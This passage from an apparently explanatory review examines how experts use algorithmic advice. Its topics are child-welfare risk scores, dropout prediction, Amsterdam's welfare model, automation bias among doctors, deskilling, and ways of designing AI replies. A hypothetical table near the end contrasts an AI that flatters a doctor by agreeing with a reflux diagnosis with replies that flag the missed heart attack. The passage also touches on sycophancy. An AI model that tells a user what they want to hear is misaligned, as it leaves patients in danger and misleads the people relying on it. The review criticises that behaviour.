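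The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. A fairly simple statistical model, trained on about 500,000 earlier records, calculated the score mainly from the household's past contact with child protection. The model did not use the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud before anyone looked up the score.

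From November 2020 to March 2022, the software showed or withheld the score at random for 4,681 children. All children in a household got the same assignment and kept it if somebody reported them again. The teams didn't have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

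| Outcome after the first referral | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | 34 fewer (21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per 1,000 children | 543 | 69 fewer (13%) | 0.112 |
| Admissions with a diagnosis of maltreatment per 1,000 children | 12 | 2 fewer (16%) | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% on a combined index of harm | 1.5% | 0.9 points lower (60%) | 0.004 |

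The standard error for injuries implies a 95% confidence interval from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 children to 3 more. The combined index, which averages six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six kinds fell. The researchers had planned to study the six measures, but they chose how to combine them later and had not planned the test of the worst 1%. The results are good but not conclusive evidence that the score protected children. They are also less striking than those in the January 2025 version of the paper, where Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries.

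### Better choices without following the score

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. In this county, high-scoring children were hardly more likely than others to get an investigation, with or without the tool. Some already had an open case or a recent visit. The law also requires an investigation for some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and therefore a low score.

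An early draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-risk children. This finding disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow group that never consulted the tool.

Teams with the score did choose differently among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the children whom teams without the score decided not to investigate, although the difference is only borderline significant. Nobody investigated either group, so the teams with the score had probably become better at recognising who was safe. The reasoning is similar to that about the judge. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

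The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new in a family's situation. The score summarised years of records, which may have left them more time to think about the current allegation. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number, right or wrong, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history. A trial could test this by showing some teams a short written summary instead of a score.

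Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and algorithm together did better than either alone. They tested the combination against workers alone in a randomised trial, but could not test it against the algorithm alone because the law ruled out letting the algorithm decide by itself. They instead calculated what would have happened if the investigations had gone to the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without a visit, which favoured the algorithm. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for augmentation is therefore stronger than the evidence for synergy.

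The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. But teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and access to the score seems to have stopped this. Only 170 Black children took part, so this result needs confirmation elsewhere. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for all referrals.

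A second randomised trial found a different pattern of use. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

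Together, the two trials make it more plausible that scores can help in child protection, but they measured different outcomes. In Colorado, the score had no clear effect on later referrals. Grimon and Mills consider referrals an unreliable measure because they depend on who notices a family. Foster care placements are even harder to interpret because they may protect a child or separate her from her parents unnecessarily. An increase in placements means the agency acted differently, but not necessarily that children benefited.

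### When the score is wrong

Scores also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its hotline workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which also produced a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the tool showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed her supervisor's approval not to investigate. For more than a year, a software fault sometimes entered zeros for facts such as a family's past contact with services, so workers saw the wrong score.

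*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault in the tool to test whether workers would follow wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was wrong. They also investigated many families whose displayed scores were too low.

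The extended version, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), covers 10,946 referrals from after the launch and supports only part of this optimistic account. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as in comparable cases with a correct score. Those investigations also led more often to services or to the reopening of an old case. If workers had relied on the displayed score, they would have investigated such families less.

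However, workers investigated families with a wrong mandatory flag more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. This may be a sign of automation bias, but the evidence is weak because only 41 cases had a wrong flag. The pattern did not show up in the 2020 analysis because it compared wrong flags with correct ones. To find out whether a flag influences workers, researchers need to compare it with no flag.

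The fault also did not affect families at random. Families with wrong scores may have differed from others in ways that workers could hear on the phone, and this alone could explain some of the apparent corrections. Most errors were also small. The workers could open the original records, which were still correct, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Officials elsewhere may lack these advantages, and they do not always use advice this selectively.

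The racial gap in the workers' decisions was 9 percentage points both before and after the tool was launched. After the launch, they investigated 62% of referrals that involved Black children and 53% of other referrals. If the county had investigated the referrals with the highest scores instead, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

An older evaluation of the tool found better accuracy for children workers chose to investigate, but perhaps slightly worse accuracy for those they did not, according to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*.

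Allegheny County still uses its screening tool, according to the Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, but has changed what it predicts. The original version combined the risk of foster care with the risk of another referral. The department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that later versions predict only removal from home because a high risk of another referral could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

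The tool remains controversial. AP (2022) reported that families were not allowed to know their scores, which makes the scores hard to challenge. In April 2026, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple whose child the county had removed. Although the defendants are all people, the group expects the case to be about the algorithm too. The ruling doesn't settle whether the county or its tool was unfair to the couple.

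### Predicting need without help to give

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a risk score for every pupil in grades six to nine, roughly ages 11 to 15. The scores came from the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil. According to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020), the system searched through many candidate models and averaged the best ones.

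Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The scores accurately sorted pupils by risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates a little, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

The problem probably arose after teachers saw the score. Wisconsin gave schools no instructions on how to act on it and did not systematically record what help pupils received, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Without those records, nobody can tell whether schools offered help that didn't work or offered very little. Teachers may also have already known which pupils were struggling.

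Early warning systems can work better elsewhere. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment by Faria and colleagues in which they reduced chronic absence and course failures. Better attendance and fewer failed courses are steps towards graduation, but a pupil who attends more often may still leave school before graduating.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin could have directed help almost as well by looking only at pupils' schools and districts. In an invented example, two schools have 500 pupils each, and 150 pupils will drop out of the first and 15 out of the second. If the state can pay for 500 places on a support programme, giving them all to the first school reaches 150 of the 165 pupils who will drop out. Choosing pupils by a perfect individual score could reach only 15 more.

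The individual score has a larger advantage if there are only 100 places and the score can distinguish between pupils in the same school. But if most differences in risk are between schools, it adds little. Money for the whole school might also pay for smaller classes or a bus service, which officials would not think of from a list of pupils.

Even a good prediction of each person's risk doesn't show who would benefit most from help. Suppose Ana has an 80% risk of dropping out because her family needs her wages, and a maths tutor would reduce it to 78%. Ben has a 40% risk because he is failing maths, and the same tutor would reduce it to 20%. A school that ranks pupils by risk gives the tutor to Ana, although Ben would gain ten times as much. Ana needs help more than Ben does, but the school doesn't have the kind she needs. The Colorado teams may have made a similar distinction when they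 passed over high-scoring families for whom another investigation would have changed little.

### A careful design that failed in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to identify applications for social assistance that deserved a closer look. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the project, which MIT Technology Review investigated with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city tried to avoid the discrimination that had discredited earlier welfare algorithms. It followed the recommended practices for responsible AI, spent heavily on the project, and revised the model when tests revealed bias.

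From April to July 2023, Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applications. The model used 15 pieces of data to label each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label, according to the city's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms. The pilot was meant to test whether this process was better for residents. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the model.

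A model can pass a fairness test on old data but fail on new applications if the mix of applicants changes or a correction for one group shifts mistakes to another. Selective labels can also cause this, because officials discover errors mostly in the applications they choose to investigate. If they used to examine one group more closely, the old data will contain more known errors from that group, even if other groups made just as many.

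In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. A welfare applicant is affected by how long an investigation delays her money, what officials ask of her and whether they treat an honest mistake as fraud. Two groups could be wrongly flagged at the same rate, yet the delay could harm one far more than the other. Still, statistics about real applications gave Amsterdam a good reason to stop that tests on old data had not.

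A city could learn much of this before a score affects anyone. It could calculate scores for new applications without showing them to officials, and have officials investigate a random sample. If 50 of 1,000 sampled applications contain serious errors, the city can count how many of the 50 the model would have flagged, and how many of the other 950 it would have flagged wrongly, separately for women and men. Random investigations also inconvenience honest applicants, and 50 errors leave few in each group if the city compares several groups. But the investigations would reveal errors in applications that officials would otherwise have approved without investigation.

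## How experts come to accept wrong advice and what helps them catch it

An expert who works with an AI can make three kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor and an AI read the same chest X-rays. If the AI marks a harmless shadow as cancer and she agrees, she has followed a wrong recommendation. If the AI overlooks a tumour and she doesn't look for one because nothing is marked, she has missed a problem the AI did not mark. If it marks a real tumour and she dismisses the mark, she has rejected correct advice.

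Agreeing with the false mark and missing the unmarked tumour are both examples of automation bias. Dismissing a correct mark is the opposite mistake, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a hospital warns its doctors that the AI is often wrong, they may check its marks more carefully but also dismiss more of the correct ones. In the earlier X-ray formula, this would raise *h*, how often the doctor keeps her own correct answer, and lower *a*, how often she accepts the AI's correct advice.

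### How often experts make each mistake

Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI, but the researchers had simulated the AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

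| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong after a wrong suggestion. The table compares results after good and bad suggestions but does not show how radiologists did alone, so part of each gap may be due to good suggestions helping them.

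The simulated AI was also wrong in 30% of cases, far more often than software in clinical use. If inexperienced readers reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong in 2% of cases, its errors would lower their overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points instead of 18. But they might trust a more reliable AI more and check it less.

Doctors have made the same mistake with real patients and older software. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart drugs and blood thinners.

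Experts find it harder to catch an AI's mistake when it fails to flag a problem, because there is no advice to question. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as an all-clear.

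Officials may ignore an algorithm's advice more often than they defer to it. In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed officials and found that most combined the advice with their own judgement. Ignoring it was the next most common response, and deference was rare. But people may not notice when they defer, so interviews probably undercount deference.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) had better evidence in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, because they analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and seldom changed a decision to match a score, partly because the tool lacked information about the family's situation. The researchers found no resistance to algorithms on principle. Ignoring a mid-range score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the score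 may add little to what the worker already knows.

### Doctors who received deliberately flawed advice

In ordinary work, nobody may know which advice was wrong until much later. Qazi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose to read recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them, selected at random, got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

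Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Reading the advice was voluntary, but about 70% of participants read it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

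Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. That gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. No group worked without AI, so the study doesn't show how large each effect was. Suppose doctors would score 70% on a case alone, 85% with correct advice, and 57% with wrong advice. The gap would be 28 points, but wrong advice would cause only 13 of them.

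The course did not make the doctors immune to the errors. It may still have helped, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

### Why wrong advice gets through

Checking advice takes time, and many public services have too little. Wu (2025), in *Routinized Deference*, argues that child protection workers in the United States default to an algorithm's recommendation when under time pressure. Wu used records from 2010 to 2023 to compare changes in places that adopted screening algorithms with changes elsewhere. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but investigators confirmed maltreatment substantially less often.

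Wu interprets this as a loss of the agencies' capacity to judge cases, but the agencies may instead have started to investigate different families. Such records show what happened to cases, not how workers reasoned. The transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed are more direct evidence of reasoning, and they show little deference.

Time pressure can't fully explain the doctors' mistakes in Pakistan. They had 75 minutes for six cases, somewhat longer than a busy Kenyan clinical officer has for six patients, and they had no patients to examine. A registry entry for the trial, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also lists fatigue and reduced vigilance as possible causes, but the trial did not vary either.

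Vigilance is hard to maintain when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a doctor consults it 50 times a week, the probability that it makes no errors in a given week is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an AI makes one error in every 50 outputs and each check takes two minutes, an expert who checks everything spends an average of 100 minutes per error. She may reasonably feel that this wastes her time. If she stops checking, she will no longer notice the errors that do occur, so her experience will seem to confirm that she was right to stop.

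The experiments measure how doctors respond to frequent errors in a short test, so they don't reproduce this gradual loss of attention over months of using a mostly reliable tool. The simulated AI in Dratsch's study was wrong in 30% of the test images, and half the cases in the flawed group of Qazi's trial contained an error.

An expert may also stay too close to the first answer she sees, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a radiologist who worries about faint spikes around a lump. The AI gives the lump a low risk score, so she reports it as probably benign, and a biopsy later shows cancer.

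An expert can also anchor on her own first answer, and may then reject correct advice. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that some doctors had held on to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions, but they had not tested this, and ineffective prompts were another possible reason.

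*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when they find advice harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a language model's diagnosis may take her as much thought as reaching one herself. Explanations don't reliably help. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations improved medical students' decisions when an algorithm was right but worsened them when it was wrong.

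### When doctors see the results and still trust the AI

Experts might eventually notice that an AI is wrong if they saw what happened to the people they served, but they often find out late or never. Even immediate feedback may not be enough.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 doctors recruited online. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, and the doctor knew nothing else about them. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

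The labels had no effect on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

In the table, the number of recoveries is the average to expect from how often the doctors gave the drug.

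| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Patients who recover | Doctors' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 19 of 30 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 14 of 30 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 21 of 30 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 21 of 30 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the patients with the "high" label, so more of those patients recovered. A doctor who counted only recoveries would have concluded that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To discover the mistake, she would have needed to compare patients with different labels who had received the same treatment.

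Most of the harm fell on the patients with the "low" label. The doctors withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30, and six or seven more of those 13 would have recovered with it.

In the second experiment, the doctors could have compared treated with untreated patients and learned that the drug was useless. But they left only six or seven patients with the "high" label untreated, so they had little to compare. Most treated patients recovered, which made it easy to credit the drug.

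These were hypothetical cases, so the results don't show how often doctors would make such mistakes on a ward, where they could consult a patient's history and choose among several treatments. The researchers also did not tell the doctors whether the AI had been validated, so the doctors may have assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who followed the labels could have been sensibly deferring to an established system. That explains the prescriptions better than the ratings, because a doctor could follow the labels and still report that the drug worked equally well in both groups.

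The mistake also isn't specific to AI. Members of the public had made it in earlier experiments in which researchers did not attribute the labels to an AI. In the first experiment with doctors, their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought the labels were had no clear effect on how often they gave the drug. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

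### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may follow advice about a person more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. They gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. In their first experiment, participants showed no automation bias, as they were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

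In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The repeat took place soon after a national scandal in which the authorities used a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the evidence for selective adherence is still weakest among the people who make such decisions.

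Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, discuss a related tendency to stick with a conclusion one already prefers. If a caseworker suspects a family, she may accept a high risk score without question but look for reasons to dismiss a low one, and so fail to test her opinion against the score.

If selective adherence does occur, a fairness test of the algorithm alone won't detect it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 majority and 100 minority teachers. If officials follow 30 of the predictions about majority teachers and 50 of those about minority teachers, the decisions are unequal even though the algorithm made the same number of errors for each group. To detect this, an agency has to compare how often officials override the algorithm's advice for each group, separately for right and wrong advice.

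### Losing the ability to work without AI

Experts can catch an AI's mistakes only while they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark possible growths on the screen. AI raised detection in a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it.

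Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

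Because this was an observational before-and-after comparison, the season or the mix of patients could also explain the fall. In an invented example where doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, the share of older patients would have to drop from 56% to 16% for age alone to explain the fall. A change that large would be hard to miss, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors. But a few smaller changes could add up, and a comparison with centres that had not introduced AI would help to rule them out.

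Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have paid less attention when they knew the AI was off, or rushed those examinations. These explanations need different remedies, because practice restores a lost skill but doesn't make a doctor more attentive. The study was also too short to show whether the fall lasted.

Sánchez last searched in August 2026 and found no other direct study of how doctors perform without AI after working with it regularly. He chose the studies alone and did not aim for a complete list, so there may be others.

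A loss of skill of this size would not by itself justify switching the AI off. If AI raises detection by 14.4 points when it is on and lowers it by 6.0 points when it is off, detection improves overall as long as doctors use it in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. This estimate combines results from different groups of patients, so it is only a rough guide. The loss would matter most in an emergency or at a hospital without the AI.

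### Recording a judgement first

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the expert record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with an explanation.

Sweden's MASAI trial shows that practising radiologists can work this way in a large screening programme. According to Conti and colleagues, they first read each mammogram without the AI's marks and then looked at any marks. The AI group still needed far fewer readings than standard screening. But all radiologists in the AI group read in this order, so the trial can't show how many errors the order prevented.

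Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice helps only if the expert can then tell which answer is better. The Nigerian health workers all wrote a plan first, yet they accepted good and bad suggestions from the AI at almost the same rate. Writing down a plan may also make some experts more attached to it and more likely to reject correct advice.

How much time experts need to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at the image anyway, so recording her opinion adds only a few seconds. A doctor who had to write her own discharge summary before seeing the AI's draft would save no time. She could instead list the three or four facts the summary must contain and check the draft against her list, which would also help her notice omissions.

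### Forced pauses and targeted warnings

*Cognitive forcing functions* are features that make people stop and think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several in an online experiment with 199 people, such as making participants wait for the AI's answer or decide for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced that reliance most. The participants were also not practising experts making decisions in their own field.

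A pause also takes time, even when the advice is right. If a clinician sees 40 patients a day, a 20-second pause for each adds about 13 minutes to her day. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, also argue that a pause helps only if people recognise when a question is beyond their expertise. A cardiologist who stops to think about an unfamiliar skin disease may still not know enough to spot an error in the advice.

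A warning that appears only when the advice looks doubtful would interrupt people less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors worked on six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

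Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the signals together, so it doesn't show whether the traffic light would work without the benchmark figure. Other models may also detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than errors a model makes on its own. If several models learned the same mistake from similar data, they could all mark it green.

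### Training on the AI's errors

Telling doctors to be critical may not help much if they don't know where an AI tends to fail. *Do as AI say* (2021) proposes that they practise on a library of cases that show the system's strengths and weaknesses. Penda's library could include notes with "FGC", the abbreviation that its tool misread. The paper leaves open how best to design this training and doesn't measure its effect.

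An hour of practice would take little time compared with a pause in every visit. But a software update can change which errors the AI makes, so a hospital would need to replace the practice cases regularly. A trial could have some doctors practise on the AI's known errors and others on ordinary cases, then test both groups on new cases, some with right advice and some with wrong. Including both kinds of advice would show whether the training improved the doctors' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

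### Feedback on results

Penda's 2025 rollout provides some evidence from practising clinicians. Feedback and coaching roughly halved the share of visits with unresolved red alerts, though they took up managers' and coaches' time. But clinicians learned only how often they had ignored the AI, not how often it had been right. Such feedback can make clinicians less likely to reject correct advice but also more likely to accept wrong advice.

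A better report would show how patients fared when the clinician followed the AI and when she overrode it. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that she would also need help to make the right comparison. If she saw 60 results one after another, she might miss a pattern that would be obvious in a table of recovery rates by label and treatment. The experiments didn't include such a table, so this is still untested. In practice, the patients she treats may also be sicker than those she doesn't, which would make even a clear table misleading.

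### Regular work without AI

Regularly working without AI might preserve an expert's skill, but it could harm patients. At the detection rates in Repici's trial, doctors who did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients than if they had used it for all 1,000. Sánchez proposes auditing how well doctors perform without AI, but says these audits still need testing.

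Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, which would take time but put no patient at risk. A clinic could also hide the AI's marks until the doctor has examined a section of the intestine and then show her what she missed. She would get immediate feedback and still have the AI's help before the examination ended. She might have to go back over some sections, so the clinic would need to measure how much longer this takes and how well patients tolerate it.

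A clinic would need many examinations to measure one doctor's skill. The 19 Polish doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period. A doctor would find adenomas in about ten of 34 patients at the earlier detection rate and in about eight at the later rate. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the clinic would have to combine several doctors' results or follow each doctor for much longer than three months.

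## How the AI should speak and act in a shared decision

Training and practice change what the expert does, but a hospital can also change how the AI replies to her. Two AIs with the same medical knowledge can lead to different decisions if one praises her plan and the other points out a problem.

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man comes to a clinic with sweating and a burning pain in his chest. The doctor thinks he has acid reflux and plans to send him home with an antacid. She enters this in his notes and asks the AI for its opinion. The notes contain no result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

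Suppose 10 of 100 such patients are having a heart attack and the other 90 have reflux. The table shows what might happen to all 100 after each of four replies.

| The AI's reply | What the doctor does | Heart attacks sent home | Reflux patients sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that it is reflux | Sends everyone home | 10 | 0 |
| Insists that it is a heart attack | Sends everyone to hospital | 0 | 90 |
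| Points out that reflux rarely causes sweating | Examines them again and sends 27 to hospital | 3 | 20 |
| Asks for the troponin result | Orders the test and sends the 18 who test positive to hospital | 1 | 9 |

Agreeing with the doctor is pleasant but doesn't help the ten patients in danger. Insisting protects them only if she does what the AI says, and she may soon stop listening to an AI that is wrong nine times out of ten. Mentioning the sweating gives her a fact she can check and lets her draw her own conclusion.

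The question works best here because the missing result distinguishes most heart attacks from reflux. It would be a bad reply if the laboratory took two days, or if the man were about to collapse, in which case the AI should tell her to call an ambulance. An AI can also combine replies, for example by mentioning the sweating and then asking about troponin.

### How sure the AI is

The AI could also tell the doctor how confident it is. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right, so that the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. A hospital can test this on past cases with known answers. If the AI is right in only 70 of 100 cases where it was 80% confident, it is probably overconfident, because a calibrated AI would usually be right in 72 to 88 of them.

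An AI's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. An AI that gets 850 of 1,000 cases right could state 85% confidence every time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

Suppose another AI also gets 850 right, but states 90% confidence in 800 cases and 65% in the other 200. Suppose also that the doctor alone would get 80% of each group right. If she follows the AI in the 800 cases and her own judgement in the 200, she would get 720 + 160 = 880 right, more than either would alone. As with deferral, this helps only if she does better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about.

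Experiments suggest that people pay attention to stated confidence but don't always make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right. Their decisions did not become more accurate, possibly because they had too little information that the AI lacked. The participants were not professionals judging cases in their own field.

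The best evidence about doctors comes from a trial of warning signals by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, but its accuracy ratings came from other language models, not from the AI's confidence in its own answer.

Language models usually convey confidence through wording instead of numbers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hospital could therefore test whether its AI's advice is right more often when it says "almost certainly" than when it says "probably".

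### Explanations that inform or persuade

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An explanation can therefore persuade a doctor without helping her judge the advice. This may be why explanations did not reliably help the medical students whom Khanna and colleagues studied.

The X-ray example from the second section shows the difference. As before, *a* is how often the doctor accepts the AI's correct advice and *h* is how often she keeps her own correct answer.

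| Effect of the explanation | *a* | *h* | Readings right | AI mistakes the doctor corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 846 | 48 |
| It persuades her | 0.8 | 0.4 | 856 | 32 |
| It helps her judge the advice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 872 | 48 |

The persuasive explanation raises overall accuracy because the AI is right more often than the doctor when they disagree. But she also corrects a third fewer of the AI's mistakes. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy would consider the explanation a success and miss this effect, so they have to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

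An explanation is more likely to help if it refers to something the expert can check. "Reflux rarely causes sweating" gives the doctor a symptom to check in the patient, whereas "the overall picture suggests a heart problem" only repeats the conclusion. Similarly, if an AI marking an essay quotes the sentence that contains the mistake, the teacher checking the mark can decide in seconds whether she agrees.

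### Asking before answering

An AI can also ask for information instead of guessing. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested this on 30 invented management decisions. Each contained three ambiguities, such as an undefined goal of "broad market adoption". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about the ambiguities, and three management academics answered them. Gemini then made its recommendations with none, two or all three of the ambiguities resolved.

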